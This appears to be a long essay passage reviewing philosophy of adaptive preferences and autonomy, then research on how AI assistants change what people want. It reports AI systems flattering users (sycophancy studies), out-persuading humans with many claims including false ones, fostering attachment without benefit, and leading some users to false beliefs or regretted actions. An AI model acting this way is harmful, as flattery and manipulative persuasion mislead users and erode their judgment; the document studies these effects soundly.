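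An upbringing thorough enough to produce a desire can also produce approval of that upbringing. Christman therefore discounts approval that comes from influences that prevent a person from reflecting properly. But those influences are hard to identify, because most of what people reflect with, including their language and sense of what is normal, also came from their surroundings.

### Reasons that have to stay hidden

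Colburn offers a partial answer. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and he sets two conditions for deciding for oneself. The first is endorsement: the person would judge what she is pursuing valuable if she thought about it, even if she never has. His example is a gifted geneticist who could also have been a concert pianist and went into cancer research without ever comparing the two careers. She knew what else she could do and could have explained her choice if asked.

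The second condition, independence, requires that nothing interfere with her reflection so badly that she is no longer the one deciding. Colburn doesn't fully define independence, but he says that covert influence rules it out. An influence is covert when it can explain what someone wants only as long as she doesn't know about it.

The fox's change of mind is covert, meaning that it depends on his not knowing what caused it. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he couldn't go on believing this if he realised that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. Hunger isn't covert, because a person who learns exactly why she gets hungry still gets hungry. Colburn can therefore condemn sour grapes without condemning every want that forms unconsciously. He accepts character planning because the planner knows what she is doing and why. He even allows that she might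 ask an expert to change her wants by methods she won't notice, since she made that decision openly.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences that form covertly. He has elsewhere defended many adaptive preferences as fully rational and worth pursuing, and he relies on the person's own appraisal to distinguish these from irrational ones. This view is attractive because a preference can have a poor origin and still be good to have. For example, someone who took up the piano only to annoy her brother may be right to love it forty years later.

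The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Colburn accepts that when a person discovers a covert influence on her preference, she will either find other reasons for the preference or disown it. If she finds other reasons, the influence no longer explains why she has the preference, and his objection does not apply. So a preference that someone keeps after honestly examining its origin is acceptable on either view. They disagree about the person who has not yet examined it, because Colburn thinks her autonomy is already compromised, even if she would keep the preference after doing so.

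Bruckner's test also needs an account of what counts as reflection, which he acknowledges requires more work. A minute's thought is too little, because it can leave someone approving of almost anything, but nobody would pass if the test required knowing everything relevant about the alternatives.

### Respecting the preference and blaming the conditions

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, is more concerned with how people are affected when others call their preferences adaptive. She distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens: letting them act on their own view of a good life, and treating them as authorities on their own good, which means not officially declaring their considered view of it false.

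Nussbaum's approach provides the first kind, because governments must offer the capabilities on her list but citizens need not use them. Terlazzo argues that it does not provide the second, because if someone has thought carefully and sees no value in an item on the list, the state tells her that she has misunderstood what makes her own life human.

The unfairness is clearest when two people hold the same view. Suppose two women believe that girls should not go to school. One went to school, and the other had no chance to. If a preference is adaptive only when deprivation caused it, the first woman counts as an authority on her own good but the second doesn't. Even if the second woman later gets an education, thinks the matter through and reaches the same conclusion, her preference would still count as adaptive on the reading of Nussbaum that Terlazzo finds most plausible, and she could escape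 the label only by changing her mind.

Terlazzo sketches an alternative in which preferences are adaptive if people would be very unlikely to want them after careful thought in better circumstances. On this account, the fault lies in the circumstances, because people had no chance to find out what they wanted. Lists like Nussbaum's would still help identify what usually prevents this. If someone has had that chance and kept her view, others should accept it.

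Bykvist's point about informed preferences applies here too, since better circumstances might change the character of the person judging them. But with this approach we can respect what someone wants now and still criticise the conditions that led her to want it.

### Three translators

Suppose that three translators lose their commissions in the same year and that all three are teaching Portuguese five years later.

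The planner saw that the work would not come back. She decided to learn to care about something else, chose teaching because it used what she knew, and stopped reading the trade newsletters that made her miserable.

The drifter started teaching a few classes to pay the rent. She never decided to change, but one day she noticed that she hadn't thought about commissions for months. When she considers how this happened, she accepts that she lost interest because the work ran out. She is glad it happened, because she likes her students and no longer works alone.

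A literary translator used to spend a week on a difficult page. Since the work stopped paying, she has started telling people that literary translation was never a real skill, that it was glorified typing, and that she is better off without it.

The four accounts of autonomy that give the clearest verdicts would judge them roughly as follows:

| | Planner | Drifter | Belittler |
|---|---|---|---|
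| Elster | Autonomous | Not autonomous, if the change happened behind her back | Not autonomous |
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, if she approves of her new attitude |
| Christman | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous, if she is deceiving herself |
| Colburn | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

The planner has lost no autonomy on any of these views, and the drifter has lost some only on Elster's. Since most people's wants probably change the way the drifter's did, this is a stronger reason to doubt Elster's test than to doubt her autonomy. She can state the whole cause of her change and still hold her new preference, but the belittler can't. If the belittler admitted that she despises translation because it no longer pays, she would have to stop despising it or find a better reason. On Bruckner's view, the belittler's preference for teaching could still be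 a good one, provided it survived that admission.

Only Frankfurt's account implies that the belittler has kept her autonomy, and this seems to be a mistake. The earlier test, in which each woman is offered her old commissions at the old rates, helps to show why. The planner could reasonably accept or decline, and the drifter would probably decline. The belittler might discover that she had wanted the work all along, as the fox might if he could reach the grapes. Her contempt also overshoots in the way Elster described. She could have said that translation was over but had been worth doing, and kept her pride in twenty years of work.

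Nussbaum and Khader would probably not criticise any of the three, as long as each has enough to live on and is free to do something else. They want to know when other people should intervene, for example through a development programme, and a woman's unfairness to her old profession doesn't call for that. An account of autonomy addresses a narrower question, whether a person's wants are her own, and they might not be even when her life is comfortable.

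The planner seems a harder case on Terlazzo's approach. She chose her new preferences knowingly, but she would never have sought them if the work had continued. She may be autonomous and still have a complaint about how she lost her trade. A survey finding that most former translators were content would be evidence about how they were living now, but it would be wrong to treat their answers as consent to what had happened to them.

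### The happy slave

Someone could also adapt by losing the wish to make decisions. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that this would be a loss however well the person's life went. He imagines AGI that acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they do, and he stresses that it is aligned. People first let it choose what they watch, and later whom they date, which job they take and how they vote. Once its choices are reliably better, people who insist on making their own must accept worse results. Institutions also come to prefer its decisions, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to do without it.

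Krook compares these people to the "happy slave" of American pro-slavery writing. Defenders of slavery in the South claimed that enslaved people were happy, and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. His argument seems to run as follows:

1. An enslaved person suffers a grave loss even if she appears content.
2. She suffers it because someone else controls her life.
3. Someone who leaves every decision to an AI system also lives under another's control.
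4. So contentment can't make up for her loss either.

The first step of Krook's argument could mean either that enslaved people were not truly happy or that freedom matters more than real happiness. Krook mostly argues that they were not truly happy. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's testimony shows that white observers badly misread what they saw, but it doesn't show that freedom matters more than real happiness. Krook needs that second claim because in his scenario people's lives do go better in other respects.

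He assumes that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. This is hard to accept without some limit. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A passenger in one of these cars still decides where to go, and few people would deny that the added safety can make up for giving up the steering.

The comparison with slavery in the third step is also weaker than it looks. Slaveholders used violence, took the proceeds of enslaved people's work and prevented them from leaving. The AI system that Krook imagines works for the user's benefit, and the user turned to it voluntarily. The two cases could still share the inability to leave. Krook draws on a definition of a free person as someone who is not subject to another's arbitrary power. By that definition, the slave of a kind master is unfree because the master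 could become cruel and the slave could not leave, while a client who can dismiss her adviser is free even if she takes his advice every day.

His other analogy supports this reading. In a conservatorship, a court appoints a guardian to make a person's decisions because it finds her unable to make them well. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, although she was well enough to go on tour. She could not end the arrangement by changing her mind, and in June 2021 she had to ask a judge to end it.

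Handing decisions to AI, then, need not be a loss of autonomy if the person can reverse that choice. But a person can have the right to reverse it and still be unable to do so. Suppose the planner lets an assistant decide which classes she teaches, what she reads and whom she sees, and she can switch it off whenever she likes.

Someone who relies on AI might no longer be good at deciding. Krook cites a Microsoft survey of 319 people who use generative AI in office and professional work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. These self-reports can't show that confidence was the cause or that the skill would not return with practice. Krook says only that people may need a long time to recover it.

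Other people might also stop accepting a person's decisions. Krook imagines a self-driving car that won't take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a wet night because the roads are dangerous. If insurers no longer covered human drivers, she might be unable to drive herself there even if she switched the system off.

She might also have stopped wanting to decide, which would be the hardest of these problems to notice. If becoming bad at making her own choices has led her to tell herself that it was never worth the trouble, she is in the fox's position and will never use the switch. To other people, she would look just like someone who had considered the matter and was satisfied.

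She could find out which she was by making her own decisions for a month every year, while she still can do so competently. If she then returned to the assistant, knowing what she was giving up, Colburn could say she was living by her own decision. The experiment would be much harder for a whole society. For example, a hospital that had dismissed its doctors ten years earlier could not bring them back for a month to see whether it still preferred the machine.

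## Is AI already changing what people want?

Suppose the translator talks with an AI assistant most evenings during her first year of teaching. The assistant could change her beliefs, for example by convincing her that language schools are hiring. It could also affect a choice she makes that evening, such as whether to apply for a job. After some months, she might crave the conversations. Her values might also change, so that she cares less about exactness and more about whether her students like her. Researchers have good evidence that AI systems affect beliefs and momentary choices, some evidence about craving, and almost none about values.

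### How often people change their answers anyway

People change their answers even when nobody is trying to influence them. To measure how often, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney (*Moral Change or Noise?*). The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many years of life a transplant would give them, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 of these choices. Six came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

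On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Someone who completed five sessions saw each repeated question ten times, so at these rates she would depart from her usual answer about twice on the hardest question and less than once on the easiest.

To separate real change from noise, Keswani and colleagues used each person's answers in a session to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature of a patient. They then checked whether her weights from different sessions predicted the same choices. If someone's answers vary but her weights don't, she is probably wavering over close cases. If her weights change too, she may have changed her mind about what matters. They split the participants at the median on both measures:

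| | Steadier answers | Less steady answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier weights | 147 people | 55 people |
| Less steady weights | 49 people | 153 people |

Splitting the group at the median meant that about half of the participants had to count as unstable on each measure, however stable people are in general. Better evidence of real change is that participants' weights differed more between sessions that were further apart, but only slightly (the correlation between time gap and agreement was −0.12). This suggests a little steady drift among a lot of fluctuation.

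Even a lasting change in weights is hard to interpret. The people with steadier answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about or got tired of reading about eight features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to know people's reasons. Answering the questions may itself have changed some preferences, as choosing does in other experiments.

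A study of AI influence therefore needs a comparison group. Random wavering mostly averages out in large groups, so it is unlikely to explain a difference in average views between people who talked to a persuasive AI system and people who talked to a neutral one.

### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people. Across three experiments, 4,055 people rated their agreement with British policy proposals from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI system or a person. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

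The AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the position they argued for. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This raised their effect to 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

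Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. (Some would have switched anyway, as the kidney study suggests.)

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of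 that persuader's claims that were false.

This suggests that many participants changed their view of a policy because they heard new claims they believed. Someone who starts supporting a policy because she now thinks it will shorten hospital queues has a new preference, but she probably already cared about the queues. If the claim was false, she now wants something that won't serve what she values. The experiments don't prove this explanation, because a long list of arguments may also make a case look strong to people who take in only a few of them.

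In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their views again, and 2,782 replied. For most of them, about ten months had passed. The effects in this group, in points relative to the comparison group, were:

| | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (not significant) |

About a seventh of the AI effect remained. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. The two studies used different models and participants, but they suggest that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The earlier study also found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message GPT-4o had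 written.

These effects are much larger than the ones OpenAI reported two years earlier. In a test from the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), spoken conversations with the AI shifted people's party preferences only 65% as much as conversations with a person did. A week later, the effect was 0.8%.

It is less clear that personalising messages makes AI much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One group of researchers found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg's earlier work found only small gains.

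A fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they thought. After a conversation with an AI system or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI conversations raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers' conversations by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and were given the same choice. By then, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect, so there is no sign that the AI made people more generous in a lasting way.

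### Advice that takes the user's side

An AI system can also influence people without arguing for anything, by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided they were, the models still took their side 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer systems have since replaced, so the rates may be different now.

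Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an AI model that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) higher than the other group did. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point (10%) lower. The differences were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a single reply to an imagined conflict. Whether people thought the reply came from a person or an AI system made no significant difference.

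These experiments compared two kinds of AI advice, so they don't show what people would have concluded by themselves. Some of the gap may exist because the less agreeable model talked people into apologising. The participants also answered straight after the conversation, and someone who felt vindicated then might still have tried to make amends a few days later.

The experiments measured how people judged one quarrel, and that judgment can change while their values stay the same. A woman who values fairness may decide, after talking to a sycophantic assistant, that she was the fair one. If this happened in every quarrel for years, though, she might mostly lose the habit of considering the other side. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or how things might look to them. Participants nevertheless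 rated these replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

### Wanting more of something while enjoying it less

A person's willingness to come back to something is weak evidence that it is good for them, because people can want things they don't enjoy. Psychologists distinguish "wanting", the drive to seek out an experience, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play long after he has stopped enjoying it.

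In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI companions change what people want. They found a pattern in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B (the numbers the model computes while producing text) that was associated with relationship-seeking behaviour. Adding the pattern gave the model's replies more humour, simulated emotion and apparent interest in the user, while subtracting it made them cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of the model with different levels of warmth, and asked them to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

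At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. People who used the warm versions were also sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month. This sadness grew by about 2 points a week among all participants, and slightly faster among those with a warm version. Participants also felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed. The warm versions increased people's intentions to seek AI companionship. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

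The pattern in Kirk's trial resembles Stigler and Becker's heroin example, in which the pleasure falls but the demand persists, more than it resembles acquiring a taste, although the effects on Kirk's participants were far milder. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to losing it. The trial shows that people can become attached to an AI system without being better off for it, but the lack of benefit doesn't show that the system harmed them.

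Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had been getting warmer each year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a little over a quarter of the full dose. A third of their participants had already used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, but only 4% did so daily.

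Conversations about personal and emotional matters also made people more reliant on the model than conversations about politics did, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and acting on its advice.

Fang and co-authors also ran a four-week randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They note that the effects of chatbots can vary considerably with someone's personality and how much she socialises with other people, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out in an average. Scales like these can show that someone is lonely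 or finds it hard to stop using a chatbot, but they have no questions that would show whether she now cares less about her career and more about her garden.

### What happens in ordinary use

In all of these experiments, researchers decided what people would talk about or how the AI would behave. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Anthropic researchers led the study and used another of the company's models to classify the conversations, so nobody had to read them.

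Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of risk. The assistant might give a user false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that her colleagues were spying on her. She might leave moral judgments to it, asking whether her partner was a bad person and accepting the answer. Or she might let it make personal decisions and write personal messages for her. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually shows only that something could go wrong.

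Only about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe cases of the other two risks were less common, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

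These figures are approximate. The classifier came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, from none to severe. A conversation it rated severe might therefore have seemed moderate to a person. The rates are so low that a few such errors per thousand conversations could change them a lot.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on those beliefs by ending relationships or confronting people. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Typically they had sent a romantic partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, then regretted it, and the remark "it wasn't me" recurred.

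Sharma and colleagues found no case in that week where a user's value judgments had visibly become distorted. This is weak evidence that no distortion occurred, because the method relied on users reporting it in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed completely wouldn't regret the change, and one who did come to regret it would probably do so months later and might never mention it to the assistant.

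The study also used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. So users' ratings can reveal harms they have noticed, but not those they haven't. Developers who train AI systems on such ratings may therefore encourage the behaviour that creates these risks. Some of the high ratings may have an innocent explanation, since people sometimes want someone else to decide for them.

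The risks became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but people may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or a different group of users may have begun leaving ratings. The increase therefore doesn't show that the assistant was gaining influence over any particular person.

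### Changes that would take years to see

None of these studies measured whether AI changes what people value over several years, or whether people are later glad of the change. The longest follow-up, at about ten months, measured policy opinions after very little contact with a persuasive AI system. The translator would have hundreds of conversations with her assistant, and an influence that fades after one conversation could last if later ones renewed it.

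Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each moves her view by 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next. Just before the second conversation, she is 5 points from where she started. After several months, she is about 9 points from where she started just before each conversation and 22 points just after. Her view would stay noticeably different for as long as the conversations continued, even though the effect of each one was temporary. The calculation assumes that every conversation works equally well, which may be wrong, since she would already have heard most of the arguments in the later ones. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions that still need research.

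A study of values would have to ask people what matters to them before they started using an assistant, and ask again over several years. A suitable comparison group would be hard to find, because people who avoid AI differ from those who use it, and both live in a society that AI is changing. Researchers could partly solve this with Kirk's method, by randomly assigning people to versions of an assistant that differ in one respect, such as how readily it agrees with them, and seeing whether the groups' values diverge. This would measure the effect of that feature, but not the effect of living with AI in general.

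Researchers would also have to find out whether people endorsed the changes. If they asked only afterwards, people might approve because their values had changed, which is the problem Paul and Sunstein found with nudges. It would help to ask participants at the start which kinds of influence they would accept, and to tell them at the end how the assistant had influenced them. Someone who kept her new preference after learning this would pass Colburn's test for covert influence. OpenAI did something similar in its 2024 persuasion test. After the final survey, it played participants recordings that argued for the other side, though its aim was to weaken any effect the experiment had had on them.

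## When does AI influence on preferences become manipulation?

A trial could show that an AI assistant had changed people's values without showing whether it had wronged them. Teachers and friends often change people's values, and most people are glad of it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper by the researcher Nora Ammann, argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. AI developers therefore have to make sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, a task Ammann calls the "value change problem".

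The duty not to prevent people's preferences from changing is easy to overlook. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it suggests only things that fit what he already likes, he may never come to care about anything new. She thinks this can wrong him even if he enjoys every suggestion, because shaping one's own life includes being able to take up pursuits that change what one values. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that because people have often been mistaken about what is worth wanting, they should protect their ability to change their minds.

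### Two ways to come to love jazz

Ammann explains legitimacy with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love the music.

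Loving jazz is fine, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it. Ammann therefore judges legitimacy by the process, much as people call an election legitimate because of how officials ran it, whoever won. This avoids having to decide whose standard to use. The translator's earlier and later selves disagree about whether a life of leisure is good, but they could still agree that she came to it by a fair process.

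Ammann's criterion is how far the person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult's methods then weakened her ability to reconsider.

Ammann's third example is closer to how AI systems influence people now. A recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had no prior interest in jazz, the company chose its algorithm mainly to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing, but Finley could have closed the app. Ammann counts the influence as partly legitimate. That seems right, but it leaves her criterion without a clear answer in what may be the most common kind of case. She calls the criterion only a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. Children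 can seldom stop their own upbringing, yet few people think that all upbringing is illegitimate.

### Objections to the criterion

Some readers of Ammann's essays on the subject rejected her starting point. One argued that terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, are exactly the ones they don't want to change. On this view, only instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else, change, so the translator always wanted to do exacting work that helped others and has merely found a new way to do it.

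This resembles Stigler and Becker's treatment of tastes and has the same weakness, since anyone can describe Daniel's love of jazz as a new means of satisfying an old love of beauty. The reader also conceded that people are confused about which of their values are terminal, which makes the theory risky to build into an AI system. A developer might class the translator's love of translation as merely instrumental and see no harm in replacing it, even though the translator loved it for its own sake. But the reader also usefully suggested that some of people's deepest values concern how their other values should change.

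Another reader raised the case of antidepressants, which may lead someone to care about friends and work again without giving her reasons to. If a change in preferences were legitimate only when reasons brought it about, this one would be illegitimate, which is absurd. Ammann's criterion doesn't require reasons, so the change can count as legitimate if the patient chooses the medicine and can stop taking it. The criterion is harder to apply if the medicine has an effect that nobody warned her about, because she didn't choose that effect when she chose the pill. It is also harder to apply if the treatment removes her wish to stop, since she could stop in principle but never would.

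Being able to stop may not be necessary. A reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is more dangerous than going on. A person might sensibly commit to a change she can't interrupt, and be glad of it both before and after. Ammann agreed that this was a strong objection. She said that insisting on legitimacy would sometimes mean giving up good changes, and would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She prefers to give them up because she expects worse results if people with powerful technology are allowed to skip the procedure whenever they are confident of the outcome.

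The objection that most limits the idea of self-determination is that nobody is free of the influences that formed them. One reader pointed out that powerful people have long changed others' values for their own purposes, for example by stirring up nationalism. He suspected that much of the value people place on professional success, beyond the money and the enjoyment of the work, came from employers. If so, the translator's earlier desire for commissions was no more purely her own than her later contentment. Ammann agreed that people can't escape their surroundings and can only look for processes that sometimes let them see beyond those surroundings.

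Self-determination must therefore be a matter of degree rather than freedom from influence. It works better for comparing two processes than for certifying that a single process is self-determined. Daniel's friend influenced him by taking him to the concert, but she left him far more able to walk away than the cult left Elsa.

### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, leave more of the question to the person whose preferences change. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. A playlist that makes someone fonder of the cello changes her preferences but probably doesn't manipulate her.

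They draw on existing advice about influencing behaviour rather than offering one test for telling these apart. That advice favours methods that engage people's capacity for reflective choice, serve the person being influenced, and help them towards goals they already have. The last criterion is hard to apply to the translator. An assistant that persuades her to stop wanting a career changes her goals, so her existing goals can't justify the persuasion.

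Franklin and colleagues' more original contribution is the preference-change preference, a preference about how one's preferences form or change. It differs from a meta-preference, which is about what one ends up wanting. In her first bad year, the translator might have wished she cared less about commissions but still objected to flattery or a drug bringing about the change. Franklin and colleagues hold that a change can violate her preference about the process even if she likes the result.

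Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply this to software. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender system that helped with this would benefit the user, whereas one that hid every mushroom recipe would keep the user stuck with an unwanted preference. They propose that a system that can predict how a recommendation would change someone's preferences should ask for consent before making it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see.

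Asking permission would work best for single, large effects. A film can come with a warning, but the translator's assistant might change her through hundreds of short conversations, each with almost no effect. If it asked permission every time, she would soon agree without reading. It would have to ask about the overall direction of these changes, which is the hardest thing to predict.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that a system could change someone's meta-preferences so that they no longer conflict with the changes it goes on to make. Preference-change preferences are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose that in January the translator allows her assistant to influence her with information and arguments, but not with compliments or guilt. By March, it has persuaded her through argument that compliments are harmless. By June, it has used compliments to get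 her to accept a little guilt. She gave permission at every step, but she now allows methods that she would have refused in January.

Von Weizsäcker's improvement sequences had a similar problem, because whoever arranges a series of welcome steps can influence where it leads. The translator could prevent this by making her January rules permanent, but then she couldn't relax them even for good reasons. A better rule would let her loosen them only through the strict process she started with. It would allow the March change, which she made after hearing an argument, but not the June change, which compliments had influenced. This rule would not help someone whose January rules were already the product of manipulation, and it is hard to see what rule could.

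### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They contrast it with coercion, where the victim knows exactly why he acted, as when he hands his wallet to an armed robber. A manipulated person doesn't fully know why he acted as he did, so he has lost some of his authorship of the decision.

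They illustrate the point with a man who loves martinis and knows he shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they have tempted him but not manipulated him, because he can see what they are doing and weigh it up. Suppose other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He had planned to spend the evening drinking, and he decides not to only because he has read the articles. On this account these friends manipulated him, even though they helped him do what he thought best.

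The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think that manipulation can also happen openly. They count it as manipulation when someone tries to change a person's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose in ways that advance her goals, for example by preying on her emotions or biases. Many biases still affect people who know about them. Ashton and Franklin side with Benn and Lazar.

Susser and colleagues discuss a real case involving the ride-hailing company Uber. When drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes told them they were just short of an earnings target, such as $10 away from making $330. The target was arbitrary, and the message worked because people dislike stopping short of a goal. Drivers could read the message, but many wouldn't have known why it affected them, so it could count as covert. If a driver learned about the tactic and it still kept him on the road, Susser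 and colleagues would no longer count it as manipulation, but Benn and Lazar still could.

Susser and colleagues argue that what looks like open manipulation, such as a blatant guilt trip, is coercion if the target can't resist the pressure. If he can resist but gives in anyway, they say he has made his own decision, though for bad reasons. But the ability to resist comes in degrees. A guilt trip can make it much harder to think clearly without making it impossible, and a person who knows what is going on may still be at a disadvantage.

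Benn and Lazar's account has the opposite problem of counting a great deal as manipulation, since most advertising exploits some bias. They respond that how wrong manipulation is depends on how successful it is and how much worse people's choices are than they otherwise would have been. They judged targeted online advertising to be fairly ineffective on individuals, though its effects could add up across a population. That judgment may not apply to conversations with AI systems, which have shifted people's political views much more than human persuaders did.

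### An assistant that persuades openly

Suppose the translator's assistant tells her in January that it will try to persuade her to enjoy not working, because it predicts that she would be happier. Over the year, it gives her arguments, tells her what contented retired people do with their days, and suggests that she try keeping Fridays free. She can tell it to drop the subject at any time. By December, her free Friday is her favourite day of the week.

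This would not count as manipulation under either account. The assistant hides nothing, and a series of free Fridays gives the translator experience she can use to decide. The case falls between Daniel's and Finley's by Ammann's criterion, because she could stop, as Daniel could, but the idea came from the assistant.

Suppose the assistant raises the subject mainly after bad classes, when she is tired and easier to persuade, and tells her that it does this. Susser and colleagues would still find nothing hidden. Benn and Lazar could call it manipulation, because the assistant relies on her tiredness to weaken her judgment. Their verdict seems better, because knowing why the assistant chose that evening doesn't make her less tired. If the assistant hid its reason for the timing, it would be manipulative on both accounts.

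The philosopher Michael Klenk would look at why the assistant uses the methods it does. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal with a method that wasn't chosen for the purpose of revealing reasons to them. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he calls this careless influence and agrees with Benn and Lazar that manipulation is sometimes overt.

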